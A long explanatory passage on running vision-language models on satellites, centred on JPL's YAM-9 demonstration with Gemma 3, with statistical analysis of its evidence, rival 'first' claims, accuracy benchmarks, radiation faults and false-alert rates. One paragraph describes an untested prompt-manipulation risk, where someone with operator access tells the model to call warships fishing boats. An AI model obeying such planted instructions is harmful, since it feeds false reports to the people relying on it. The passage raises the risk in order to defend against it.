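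A laboratory is easier on a computer than orbit is. Prithvi, for example, ran without trouble in the laboratory but overheated its computer on the ISS. Only a test in orbit could show whether YAM-9's computer would stay cool enough to finish an answer.

### Live captures from YAM-9

That test took place on 16 April 2026, less than five months after launch. YAM-9 took new images of the Earth, and its computer passed them to Gemma 3, which analysed them entirely on board. AInauten News' *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit* (2026), which summarises a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also states that the images came from the satellite's own sensor.

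Describing newly taken images in orbit is a stricter test than running stored pictures in space. When Du and colleagues sent selected images up to the ISS, they already knew what the model would answer because they had run the same files on the ground. Nobody could do that with YAM-9's images before the satellite took them. The camera, image storage, model and the software connecting them also had to work together, in whatever light and weather the satellite met.

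ScienceAlert reported two live captures by 1 July, with more planned. Both the preprint and the press coverage describe the achievement as interpreting an image after the satellite has taken it, whereas CogniSAT-6 had also chosen where to point its camera.

Fernholz mentions two tasks, one about places where nature meets human development and the other about railway hubs. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Satellite Finds Targets on Its Own in First-Ever Orbital Breakthrough* (2026), an unsigned retelling of the story, describes both as part of the orbital demonstration.

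The two tasks may not correspond to the two captures, since an operator can run two prompts on one image or the same prompt on two. AID has 260 pictures of railway stations, so if JPL kept that category, the ground test included something close to one of the tasks, recognising a railway hub. It has no category for the edge between nature and development, the subject of the other task. A picture of houses beside a forest has a single label in AID, usually for whatever fills most of the frame, while the prompt reported in the press is about the combination. That task is therefore a better example of what a VLM adds, but the 88% is little guide to performance on it.

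Neither the ground test nor the orbital test included ScienceAlert's example of finding every railway hub in a country. France covers about 550,000 square kilometres, so photographing it once would take around 1,750 of the hypothetical frames, even without overlap or cloud. At Huang and colleagues' rate of one frame every 22 seconds, the model would need almost 11 hours to process them all. The satellite would also have to combine the answers so that a station at the edge of two frames wasn't counted twice. Two captures could test only the first part of this task, recognising a railway hub in an image.

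### Working with uncorrected images

The pictures from YAM-9 were harder to interpret than those in AID partly because they had not been through the usual processing on the ground. A camera's detector records a count for each pixel. The count depends on how much light arrives, but also on the detector, because some parts of it respond more strongly than others and all of them record a little signal in complete darkness. Software on the ground removes these effects with a calculation of this kind:

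light = (count − dark signal) ÷ gain

Gain is how strongly that part of the detector responds. Suppose two neighbouring parts, each with a dark signal of 20, record the same evenly lit field. The first has a gain of 1 and records 420, while the second has a gain of 1.2 and records 500. The formula gives 400 for both. Without it, the second would appear 19% brighter than the first. In a camera that builds its image line by line, this difference forms a stripe along the whole image, which a model might mistake for a road or a furrow.

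Further steps may line up the colour bands, reduce the effect of haze and fit the picture to a map. If the picture isn't fitted to a map, the top may not be north. A model can then correctly report that the railway runs to the left of the river, but it can't work out whether that is west unless the software also supplies the direction the satellite was facing.

Even an uncorrected image needs some preparation before Gemma 3 can use it. Many satellite cameras record 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary colour picture has 256. Dividing every value by 16 makes the numbers fit, but a dim scene with values between 200 and 600 would end up between 12 and 37, which is almost black. Software can instead stretch the scene's range to fill all 256 levels. How it does so may affect the model's output as much as the wording of the prompt.

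Skipping the other corrections saves work for the satellite's computer and lets the model start sooner. The greater practical benefit comes from skipping fine-tuning, additional training that suits a model to a particular task or instrument. Unlike the Φ-sat-1 and CogniSAT-6 teams, JPL prepared no training set to imitate the new camera's pictures. A company could use the same method to try out a model on a new satellite's first pictures, without first collecting and labelling thousands of them.

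There was good reason to doubt that this would work, because Prithvi had done worse than a coin toss at detecting cloud in Kanyini's images until Du and colleagues retrained its heads. Gemma 3 probably has an advantage because its general training included ordinary pictures of very different quality, so it may depend less on exact brightness values than a model trained on carefully calibrated satellite data. Its task was also different. People can recognise an airport in a badly exposed photograph more easily than they can judge whether cloud covers 70% of it.

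The live captures show that Gemma 3 could process uncorrected images, but not how much accuracy it lost. Researchers could measure that on the ground by giving the model corrected and uncorrected versions of the same images and counting how often it answers correctly for only one version. They could also add artificial stripes, haze and dim light to AID images, which are already labeled. Either experiment would separate the effect of the camera from that of the scene, which isn't possible with live captures of different places.

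### What two captures can establish

A single completed answer is enough to show that a VLM can fit on YAM-9, run without overheating and describe what the satellite's camera captures. Before April, an engineer could reasonably have doubted this. The team did not test the system with misleading prompts, and it asks readers to treat the findings as a "feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization", according to ScienceAlert.

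Estimating how often the system gives the right answer requires many more captures. Suppose that both answers were entirely right, and that each image had the same chance, *p*, of producing a right answer. The chance of two right answers in a row is p². A common rule is to reject any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the lowest value that survives is:

p² = 0.05, which gives p = √0.05 = 0.22

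A system that fails on more than three out of four images could therefore still have produced two successes. Two successes would happen 78% of the time if the system's true accuracy were the benchmark's 88%, and 25% of the time if it were only 50%. That makes them about three times as likely at the higher accuracy, which is weak evidence for a system that might one day be used to report floods.

The same calculation shows how quickly an unbroken run of successes would improve matters.

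| Right answers in a row | Lowest accuracy compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even ruling out an accuracy below Gemma 3's on AID would take 24 successes without a failure. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely at the start, two successes give a more favorable result, with an expected accuracy of 75% and a 95% chance that the true accuracy is above 37%. That range is still far too wide for planning a service.

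These figures assume that the captures are a fair sample of what the satellite will see. But engineers with few chances to show that a new system works have good reason to choose a clear day and a recognisable place. Success on such images is much better evidence about similar images than about a hazy coast in winter. And if both pictures contained what the operator asked for, they can't be used to estimate how often the model would report a railway hub where there is none.

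The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a right answer. A category is either right or wrong, but a description may contain five statements. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in 77% of descriptions. A reviewer who accepts a description with one small mistake would report a much higher success rate than one who doesn't.

The team could run a larger test in orbit with modest resources. They could fix the prompt in advance, take 100 images at scheduled times, and have people label them before reading the model's answers, so that a confident description doesn't influence the labels. If the model got 88 right, the sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way. The satellite could spread the processing over several days. The labellers would need the images as well as the descriptions, so the test wouldn't reduce the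 amount of data sent down, but 100 compressed frames would fit easily into one five-minute contact.

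## In what sense it was a first

Satellites have identified clouds in their own images since at least 2003, so whether YAM-9 achieved a first depends on the exact claim. ScienceAlert made the broadest claim in a headline that described a satellite's ability to identify what it saw as a first for science. TechCrunch called the demonstration the first reported use of a vision-language model in orbit, and Loft Orbital put a version of this claim in a banner on its website.

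In *NAVI-Orbital*, the JPL team claimed only that, to its knowledge, this was the first time a VLM in orbit had performed "autonomous multi-modal inference entirely onboard". Multi-modal inference means the model works on more than one kind of data at once, here an image and a written prompt.

### How the wordings hold up

ScienceAlert's headline is wrong if taken literally. EO-1, Φ-sat-1 and CogniSAT-6 identified things in their images without help from the ground. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* gives another example, OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite on which engineers tested AI software that marks clouds in images. ScienceAlert's article is more accurate than its headline because it describes the plain-language prompts, which none of those satellites could use.

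TechCrunch's claim covers only "reported" use, so earlier secret work would not contradict it. But by May 2025, developers had already reported two models in orbit that were built to handle both images and text, Space Llama and JigonGPT. Nobody has shown that either model described a new picture of the Earth, so TechCrunch's claim is correct only if "use" means interpreting a satellite's images.

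The JPL team's phrase "multi-modal inference" excludes a model that could accept images but has only responded to text. As far as the public record shows, that rules out Starcloud-1's Gemma run. Space Llama is harder to exclude because the testers may have shown it a diagram from a repair manual. The word "autonomous" doesn't clearly separate Space Llama from NAVI-Orbital either, since an astronaut types a question for Space Llama and an operator writes a prompt for NAVI-Orbital.

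The preprint's title is safer because it limits the claim to zero-shot Earth observation. AInauten News adds the condition that the images come from the satellite's own sensor. JPL's sentence omits that condition, although it most distinguishes YAM-9 from earlier language models in orbit.

### Six conditions

The table divides the claim into six conditions and applies them only to what each model did in orbit. A general model here means one not retrained for the task or the camera. A full public account names the satellite, dates the run and describes what the model did. "Not shown" means the published accounts don't establish whether the condition was met.

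| Mission | Recognises content on board | Uses its own camera | General model, not retrained | Answers in language | Takes new tasks as prompts | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1, Φ-sat-1 and CogniSAT-6, from 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| JigonGPT, by January 2025 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | In part |
| Space Llama, April 2025 | Not shown | No | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
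| Prithvi on the ISS, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| GuoXing's Qwen3, by January 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| CUHK No.1, launched February 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| YAM-9, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImageSat's Gemma-3n, by May 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |
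| Huang and colleagues' two satellites, by October 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

Only YAM-9 meets all six. It can therefore be credited with the first publicly documented demonstration of a general-purpose VLM, used without retraining, answering prompts in orbit about new images from its own satellite's camera.

The conditions attached to this first weaken the claim somewhat, since almost anything is a first with enough conditions. But most of them describe something an operator would notice. A satellite without its own camera can't report what is happening below it, and if it doesn't accept prompts, engineers have to train or install something for each new target.

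The condition about retraining matters less for the claim to be first, because the other conditions already exclude, or leave in doubt, every mission it excludes. It mainly describes how little preparation JPL needed.

### ImageSat International's work with Gemma-3n

ImageSat International, an Israeli company that operates high-resolution imaging satellites, has published the work most like JPL's. *Payload Operation using On-Board Vision Language Model* (Nevo, Fatkiev and two colleagues, 2026) describes installing Gemma-3n on a very-high-resolution satellite's payload processor, which handles data from instruments such as the camera. Gemma-3n is a version of Gemma that Google designed for phones and other small devices.

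ImageSat was due to present its work as a poster on 27 May 2026, 19 days before TechCrunch reported on YAM-9. It therefore announced its work before the press reported JPL's, though it claimed only "one of the first demonstrations". A second abstract, for a session in Salt Lake City on 25 August, has the same title and text.

The abstract is unclear about whether the model ran in space. It opens by describing a deployment on a satellite's processor that enables "on-orbit scene understanding", but its description of the test is less definite. The team put the model on a computer based on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, found that the computer could perform 200 trillion operations a second under "space-relevant power and thermal constraints", and timed the model on "satellite imagery acquired in orbit".

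The abstract seems more likely to describe a ground test than a run in orbit, though its wording fits both. Engineers often use a phrase like "space-relevant" for conditions they reproduce on the ground, for instance in a vacuum chamber. The phrase about imagery implies that the camera was in orbit, but the computer could have been in a laboratory, processing stored pictures. A team that had run the model in orbit would have had good reason to give the satellite's name and the date, and the abstract includes neither.

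The results are promising for small satellites wherever the team obtained them. The model has about 3.8 billion parameters and answered in under two seconds on a power budget of about 15 watts. At that power, one answer would use at most 30 joules, less than a hundredth of a watt-hour. But the power and speed figures may not apply at the same time. Nvidia's 32-gigabyte Jetson AGX Orin, which also peaks at 200 trillion operations a second, runs on 15 to 40 watts and reaches that peak only at the higher power settings.

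Two seconds may also cover only a small part of a very-high-resolution image, or a heavily reduced copy of it. Gemma-3n takes pictures of at most 768 by 768 pixels. A hypothetical frame 10 km square, with pixels of 50 cm, is 20,000 pixels across. If software shrank the whole frame to fit, each pixel would cover 13 m, and cars and small boats would disappear. To keep the detail, the software would have to cut the frame into 27 rows of 27 pieces:

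27 × 27 × 2 seconds = 1,458 seconds, or about 24 minutes

The abstract gives no accuracy figure or example answer. ImageSat could still claim the first by showing that Gemma-3n described the satellite's own images in orbit before 16 April.

### Chinese satellites with multimodal models

JigonGPT could be an earlier example. The model was in orbit by 30 January 2025, more than 14 months before JPL's demonstration, according to a WeChat post of 14 May 2025 by its developer, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

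The institute has not published an example of JigonGPT's work. If it released a dated image from the satellite, a question about the image and the answer the model produced on board, JigonGPT would probably be credited as the first to describe a satellite's own images in language. YAM-9 might then be first only in using a general model that nobody had adapted to satellite work.

Other Chinese satellites have either recognised objects in images, as the Three-Body Computing Constellation did, or answered questions in language, as GuoXing Aerospace's Qwen3 did, but no public account shows one doing both.

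Still, GuoXing announced at a seminar on 26 January that it was the first in the world to deploy a general-purpose large AI model from the ground to a working satellite constellation (Xinhua, 2026). The claim is narrow, because "from the ground" excludes models that engineers installed before launch, and "constellation" excludes single satellites, including JigonGPT's, which had also received its model by radio.

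Macao News and The Standard both call CUHK No.1, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's satellite, the first to carry the DeepSeek language model. This is a narrower first because it concerns one company's product. Both also report that the model enables near-real-time data analysis in orbit. Neither describes an image that the model analysed or an answer that it gave, so it isn't clear whether the model receives pictures or only works with text from other software. The satellite was in orbit two months before the YAM-9 demonstration, so there may have been an earlier run that its operators haven't described.

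### A longer run, without a date

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues, from Peking University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, claimed that theirs was, to the best of their knowledge, the first academic work to deploy and sustain VLM inference in orbit. Their paper discusses Φ-sat-1, Prithvi and Starcloud-1 but not YAM-9. The word "sustain" distinguishes their work from YAM-9 better than "academic" does, because JPL, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, could also count as academic.

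Over 72 hours, the team gave 25 requests to each of two satellites running the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba VLM. Each request contained about 32,000 tokens of images and text, and the model replied with 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. The satellites cut power to the computers 91 times, interrupting 41 of the 50 requests. OrbitWeaver saved the model's progress, and all 50 requests finished.

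This is much better evidence that a VLM can keep working in orbit than two captures are. But the team measured whether the model finished its answers, not whether they were correct.

The run could also have come before JPL's. Huang and colleagues call the satellites only Sat-1 and Sat-2 and don't date the test. Alibaba released that version of Qwen3-VL in October 2025, so the run took place at some point in the following year, before or after 16 April 2026. The team also doesn't say where the images came from. For its ground experiments it used a public collection of satellite images, and it could have sent some of those up, as Du and colleagues did with Prithvi. If the satellites took the pictures themselves and the run came before 16 April, Huang and colleagues were the first to do it, although JPL published first.

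### Runs that nobody has published

Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time* reports that Kepler Communications, a Canadian satellite company, claims to have the largest cluster of GPUs in space. Kepler confirmed that AI programs had run there but, citing non-disclosure agreements, would not say whether they included VLMs.

An earlier secret run is quite plausible, because the model and the hardware were easy to obtain. Google released Gemma 3 for anyone to download in March 2025, 13 months before JPL's demonstration, and Nvidia sells the Jetson computers commercially. Any operator with a suitable computer in orbit could have tried the same thing in that time. Military and intelligence agencies had an obvious use for it, and they rarely describe the software on their satellites. None of this is evidence that such a run took place, but it means nobody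 can establish from public sources that YAM-9 was the first satellite to do this.

A claim about the public record is easier to defend. An earlier publication would disprove it, but a secret revealed later would not.

If Kepler or a military agency disclosed a run from before April 2026, JPL would lose its claim to the first demonstration but keep its claim to the first published one. Something similar happened with RSA encryption. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the method in 1973, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. He is now credited with finding the method first, but it still carries the other three men's initials because theirs was the publication that others could check and use.

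## How far the satellite's answers can be trusted

JPL's claim to a first requires only that YAM-9 produced descriptions in orbit. Anyone acting on such descriptions also needs to know how often they are wrong, and in what way. Two captures are too few to show this, and the 88% score from the ground test covers only broad labels. Larger ground tests of similar models provide better evidence, as does a satellite whose cloud detector failed on images from its own camera.

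### Broad labels are more reliable than details

The 88% that Gemma 3 scored on AID may not hold even for other collections of aerial pictures. In *Beyond Templates*, Baltzi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 17 VLM variants zero-shot on 12 collections. They reported accuracies of 91.5% on AID, 75.4% on RESISC45 and 48.5% on RSI-CB128. These scores may come from different variants, and the models choose the text that best matches a picture, whereas Gemma 3 writes an answer. Still, the 43-point gap between AID and RSI-CB128 suggests that AID is one of the easier tests.

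Details are harder to get right than labels. The table gives scores for eight of the 28 tasks in *OmniEarth*, a benchmark from researchers at Jilin University and a Chinese satellite company. Most scores are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions with two to six options. The score for outlining measures how much the model's outline overlaps the true one.

| Task | Best of the 19 models | Qwen3-VL-8B |
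|---|---|---|
| Recognising land cover, such as forest or glacier | 89.3 | 80.6 |
| Saying how objects are placed relative to each other | 88.6 | 79.6 |
| Telling similar things apart, such as aircraft models | 63.4 | 52.5 |
| Counting objects | 60.5 | 47.7 |
| Answering questions about degraded images | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| Assessing disaster damage | 40.6 | 32.6 |
| Estimating areas, lengths and distances | 37.0 | 24.1 |
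| Outlining an object described in words | 23.0 | 7.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B has eight billion parameters, between the two smaller versions of Gemma 3, so a computer like YAM-9's could run it. Gemma 3 was not among the 19 models. The newest large models would probably score higher.

If Gemma 3 has similar strengths, an operator can trust a statement that a railway runs beside the port more than one that four ships are moored there. Measurements deserve the least trust. The wrong options differed from the true size by more than 30%, yet the best model chose correctly only 37% of the time. A flood team shouldn't rely on such a model to estimate how many hectares are under water.

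The low score for degraded images also matters for YAM-9, because its pictures were uncorrected. The researchers added blur, noise, haze, distortion and compression errors to the images. General-purpose models did better than models specialised for satellite images, which supports JPL's choice of Gemma 3. But most of the general-purpose models still got more than half the answers wrong.

One remedy for missed detail is a model trained to find objects in satellite images. *VISO* (Wang and Qiu, 2025) presents a detector that takes instructions in words and skips irrelevant parts of an image. In zero-shot detection, it scored 34.1% higher than leading VLMs on a measure that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, and it used a twenty-seventh of the computation. A satellite could run a detector like this alongside Gemma 3, but it would take up memory, and engineers would have to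 train and test a second model, work that JPL avoided.

### Details that aren't in the picture

A language model generates each word partly based on the words before it, so it may mention warehouses when describing a port simply because descriptions of ports often include them.

One of the *OmniEarth* tasks tests whether a model can pick out the true statements about an image and reject those that mention objects that aren't there. The model gets full marks for choosing all the correct options, half marks for choosing only some of them, and nothing if it chooses any wrong ones. The best model averaged 75.8 out of 100, and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 69.4. These scores don't measure how often a model invents something in a free description, where it can mention objects that weren't among the options.

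The researchers also tested the models on questions without the images. Models specialised for satellite work often did almost as well as before, so they had been relying on the wording of the questions and answers. General-purpose models relied more on the images. But on questions about seasons and about changes between two dates, they too did nearly as well without the images, partly because their scores were low even with them.

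A leading question can make the model more likely to invent details. "How badly has the flood damaged the quay?" assumes a flood, an assumption the operator can avoid with "Describe the quay and the water level." It also helps to include in the prompt that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer. The operator can check how much a prompt suggests its own answer by running it on the ground with a blank image. If the model still reports a damaged quay, the prompt needs rewriting.

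Another check is to ask the same question in several ways. Most *OmniEarth* questions come in five versions with the same meaning, and a model that answers them differently is probably not reading the answer from the image. Matching answers are weaker evidence that it is, since a model can make the same mistake five times. The check could also take up to five times as long, or nearly two minutes per image at the 22 seconds per frame that Huang and colleagues measured on their satellites.

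### How much the wording matters

Baltzi's team found that accuracy depended heavily on the text used to describe each category. They compared simple phrases, such as "a satellite photo of a port", with longer descriptions written by a language model. The longer descriptions contained more information but didn't consistently improve accuracy. The team attributes this to noise. The model that classifies the images turns each text into a list of numbers to compare with the image, and extra detail can shift that list away from images of the category. A small mathematical correction to the lists consistently improved accuracy. Engineers can't apply this correction directly to Gemma 3's written answers, because Gemma 3 doesn't choose between ready-made texts.

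Longer prompts did help in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models*, which tested SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a prompt describes. The team scored SAM3 by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The test pictures show spacecraft, so the size of the effect may be quite different for satellite images of the Earth.

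SAM3 scored 0.267 for the main body of a spacecraft when the prompt gave only the part's name. Adding that the body is "boxy or cylindrical" helped raise the score to 0.485. For solar panels, mentioning that they extend from the spacecraft raised the score from 0.367 to 0.580. Very long prompts made the model miss more parts, which fits what Baltzi's team found about excess detail.

Even with better wording, SAM3 still performed poorly on small objects. On 129 new images, it scored 0.639 for bodies and 0.598 for solar panels, but only 0.221 for antennas and 0.081 for thrusters. It often mistook struts for antennas.

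Finding a good prompt also took labelled data. The team compared wordings on 1,433 images in which people had outlined more than 8,000 parts, and it acknowledges that choosing a prompt this way is a kind of calibration for the task. An operator with a new satellite has no labelled images from its camera at first. The operator can test prompts on labelled images from another camera, but the best wording may differ between the two cameras.

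According to ScienceAlert, JPL did not test adversarial prompts, which people write to make a model ignore its instructions or give false answers. For example, someone with access to the operator's account could tell the model to describe every warship as a fishing boat. The satellite would run normally and its reports would look normal. People without specialist training can write NAVI-Orbital's instructions, which is an advantage but also increases the number of accounts an attacker could use. Operators could have a second person approve each prompt and try it on a copy of the model on the ground, though each check would make the satellite slower to redirect.

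### Correcting a model in orbit

Nobody has measured how many mistakes Gemma 3 makes because YAM-9's camera is unfamiliar, but the effect can be large, as it was on the Australian nanosatellite SpIRIT. Before launch, engineers trained SpIRIT's cloud detector, a small network with 2.5 million parameters, on 76,800 image tiles from Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels cover 10 m, while SpIRIT's cover about 200 m. In orbit, the detector recognised only 18.5% of the cloudy images in a set of 128 images from SpIRIT's own camera.

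Joukhadar and colleagues first tried to correct this without changing the model. A classifier of this kind produces a raw score, *s*, which software turns into a probability. The team added two adjustable numbers, *B* and *T*, to the conversion:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s − B)/T))

They chose *B* and *T* using images with known labels, then set a new threshold of 0.685 for *p*, above which the detector reported cloud. It then caught 47.7% of the cloudy images, but the share of clear images it recognised fell from 87.9% to 75.8%. Overall it was right 57% of the time. Answering "cloudy" every time would have been right 74% of the time, because 95 of the 128 images were cloudy. Changing the threshold couldn't fix the detector because the model gave cloudy and clear images similar scores.

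The model itself had to change, and SpIRIT's radio link ruled out the usual way of doing that. The satellite could send down about 1 megabyte a day, which it shared with other instruments, and a full image took up 6 to 7 megabytes. Sending all 128 would have taken more than two years. The team instead did most of the work without looking at the images:

1. The satellite sent down the time and place of each image and the model's raw score.
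2. Software on the ground looked up the cloud cover in weather records at 36 points around that place. If the average was above 20%, it labelled the image cloudy.
3. If the 36 values varied too much for a reliable label, the satellite sent a thumbnail of about 500 kilobytes, and a person decided. This happened for 27 images.
4. The team picked the ten images on which the model and the weather records disagreed most, and sent up only their labels.
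5. The satellite retrained the last layer of the network on those ten images, which it had kept on board.

After the retraining, the team compared the old and new models on 20 other images. The old model got two right, or eight with the adjusted threshold, and the new one got 19. But 17 of the images were cloudy, so always answering "cloudy" would have scored 17. Sixteen of the labels came from weather records, which can be wrong about the exact patch of sky in a picture. Oddly, the new model recognised every cloudy image, even though all ten of its training images showed clear sky, which should have made it more likely to answer "clear".

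The team planned to test the new version on 118 images. Faults ended SpIRIT's mission after the first 20, so the team couldn't find out whether the improvement was general or run a second round of training.

The method saves a great deal of data, but it takes time and attention. The first seven sessions, which only collected the model's scores for the 128 images, took several weeks. The 27 thumbnails, at 13.5 megabytes, would have used the whole downlink for about two weeks. The method also depends on an independent source of labels. Weather records cover the entire planet, but no comparable record shows which quays are under water. For most of Gemma 3's tasks, people would have to look at the thumbnails themselves. Retraining even part of a model with billions of parameters would need far more memory and power than SpIRIT used, so an operator might do better to use the thumbnails to improve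 the prompt.

### Errors caused by radiation

An operator will notice a bit flip that makes the computer restart, but may not notice one in the model's stored weights. The model will keep using the damaged weight until the software reloads it.

The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, a flip in the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, which makes no practical difference. A flip in the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the size of the number, changes 0.5 to 32,768, which could easily turn the model's answers into nonsense. Storing weights in 4 bits limits the damage. If the 16 possible values are 0.1 apart, a single flip can shift a weight by at most 0.8. But each group of weights shares a scale, and a flip in the scale changes the whole group.

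Damage that leaves a VLM's sentences fluent but makes some of them false is harder to spot, and so more worrying, than damage that produces nonsense. There is no good estimate of how often this happens in orbit, because neither JPL's two captures nor the 72-hour run by Huang and colleagues could reveal it.

Software can detect damaged weights with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights. If the checksum changes, the computer reloads the model from storage. Checking and reloading take some time and power, and a checksum can't detect arithmetic errors while the model is running. To detect those, the computer can process the image twice and compare the answers, which doubles the energy and heat for each image. The software would also have to choose the most likely word at every step, because otherwise the two answers might differ even without an error. The computer would still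 need the checksum, since a damaged weight would affect both runs in the same way.

### Searching for something rare

Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alerts when it searches for something rare. Suppose a satellite takes 10,000 frames and 20 of them show an oil spill. If the model recognises 88% of the spills and wrongly reports a spill in 5% of the other frames, it will produce about 18 correct alerts and 499 false ones. Both rates are invented. The 88% is close to Gemma 3's score on AID, but that score measures how often the model chose the right category, not how often it found a particular target.

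- True alerts: 20 × 0.88, or about 18.
- False alerts: 9,980 × 0.05, or 499.
- Share of alerts that are right: 17.6 ÷ (17.6 + 499), or about 3%.

The model would be right about almost 95% of all frames, but 29 out of 30 alerts would be wrong. If 2,000 of the frames showed a spill, the same model would give 1,760 true alerts and 400 false ones, so 81% of its alerts would be right. To judge an alert, an operator therefore needs to know roughly how common the target is as well as how accurate the model is.

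For rare targets, reducing false alarms helps much more than finding the last few spills.

| Clean frames wrongly reported | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Testing for a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of frames without the target.

People can also sort the alerts. If the satellite sends a 0.6-megabyte copy of each reported frame, the 517 alerts come to 310 megabytes, which takes 25 seconds to transmit at 100 megabits a second. At ten seconds per picture, a person could check them all in just under an hour and a half. That is a reasonable amount of work to find 18 oil spills, but it becomes less reasonable if the satellite takes 10,000 frames every day and watches for ten different things.

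A second model could do part of this work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 15 true alerts and 25 false ones would remain, so 38% of the remaining alerts would be right. But it would also reject some real spills, raising the average number missed from 2.4 to 4.5. In practice, the mistakes would not be independent, because both models may well mistake the same dark patch of calm water for oil.

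### Keeping the images

An operator can count the false alerts by checking each one, but can't learn about the two or three spills that the model missed, because with semantic compression the frames that show them stay on the satellite.

Loft Orbital's head of AI accepts some loss of this kind in *AI in orbit*, an article for the technology site TechRadar. The article describes urgent reports that contain a position, a time, a risk score and "perhaps a small compressed image", and puts the reduction in data at more than 99%.

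Conventional satellites lose images too. According to *OrbitChain* (2025), a satellite eventually drops most of the data it collects because the transmission queue grows too long. Those losses don't depend on how a model classified the images, but when a model selects which images to keep, the ones it misclassifies are the most likely to be lost, along with the evidence of the error.

The satellite can instead use the model's answers only to decide the order of transmission. *EARTHSIGHT* presents a system in which satellites analyse their images on board and send the urgent ones first. If the model overlooks a flood, the image still arrives, but later, if the satellite can store it until then. How quickly storage fills depends mainly on the camera. One terabyte would hold about 106,000 of the hypothetical 9.4-megabyte compressed frames, more than ten days' worth at 10,000 a day. WorldView-3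 at its maximum rate would fill it in about ten hours.

Operators could also send down a random sample of the frames that the model did not report. This works well for catching common mistakes but poorly for rare targets. In the oil spill example, a random 500 of the 9,483 frames without an alert would have a 12% chance of including a missed spill. It is faster to photograph places known to contain the target. For example, an operator looking for railway hubs could point the satellite at 100 known ones and count how many it reports. This uses imaging time that customers would otherwise pay for, and it isn't possible for oil spills or floods unless someone else has already found them.

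### Sending doubtful images to a larger model

In *A Satellite-Ground Synergistic Large Vision-Language Model System for Earth Observation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed SpaceVerse, in which a small model on the satellite answers easy questions and a larger one on the ground answers hard ones. They used the versions of Qwen2-VL with two and seven billion parameters. The larger model performed 82.7% better on average across three kinds of task, but it was again too big for the computer used in place of the satellite's.

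The difficulty is to decide which images to send. SpaceVerse does this in stages:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small extra network uses them to predict how closely the two models' answers would agree. If the predicted agreement is below 0.5, the satellite doesn't run its own model and prepares the image for transmission.
2. Otherwise the small model writes its answer. The extra network makes a second prediction, this time using the answer as well. If the result is below 0.4, the satellite prepares the image for the ground. If not, it sends the answer.
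3. Before transmitting an image, the software divides it into 100 regions and compares each with the prompt. It keeps the relevant regions in full detail, shrinks the borderline ones and leaves out the rest.

Zhang's team tested SpaceVerse on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the predecessor of YAM-9's computer, with a simulated link based on measurements from a Starlink ground station. On average, it scored 31.2% higher than the alternatives and cut the delay by 51.2%. The alternatives included using only the small model, which was fast but inaccurate, and sending everything to the ground, which took up to 4.14 times as long as answering on board. SpaceVerse scored 6.2% higher than the others when every method sent the same number of images to the ground, which is a better test of how well it chooses the images to send.

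Leaving out regions also worked well when the software chose which ones to drop based on their relevance to the prompt. Performance on an object-detection test then fell by only 4.1%, even at high compression. When the software dropped parts of the images at random to make them five times smaller, performance fell by 72.7%. Unless the satellite keeps the original image, the discarded regions can't be used to answer a different question later.

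The larger model can help only when the satellite can reach the ground. If the camera photographs the flooded port just after a pass, the satellite could send the answer to an easy question as a short message through a relay satellite. An image whose answer is doubtful might have to wait for the next ground station, so the images that most need checking would often be delayed the most.

SpaceVerse also can't catch every mistake, because its extra network learns to predict whether the small model will agree with the large one, not whether either is right. This makes the network easier to train, since nobody has to label images for it. But if both models misidentify a rice paddy as a flooded field, the network will predict close agreement, and the satellite will send down the wrong answer without having the large model check it.

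## Plans for continuous watch from orbit, and the surveillance question

The April prompts were one-off requests, but Loft Orbital wants satellites that follow the same instruction for weeks or months. Preston told ScienceAlert that a customer could have them watch a coastline for oil spills or flag new construction near a border, and would hear back only when the satellites found a match.

### What a standing instruction involves

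The satellite would store the prompt with a list of places, run it whenever it photographed one of them, and send an alert if the answer met a set condition. A single image can be enough to detect an oil slick, but to detect new construction the model has to compare the image with an earlier one and tell a new building from a longer shadow or a change of season. The models in *OmniEarth* scored poorly on questions of this kind.

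Loft's head of AI, Paul Lasserre, gave Fernholz a harder example, in which a customer asks the satellites to monitor a border and report anything "suspicious". A lorry beside a fence looks the same whether its driver is smuggling or resting. The operator would get more dependable alerts by specifying something visible, such as vehicles more than 200 m from a road, but would miss a smuggler who stays on the road.

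A customer who receives no alert also can't tell whether the coast is clean, clouds blocked the view, or the satellite's computer overheated. To help with this, the satellite could send a daily record of when it last had a clear view of each place. At 100 bytes per place, a record of 1,000 places would be 100 kilobytes, which is very little data to transmit.

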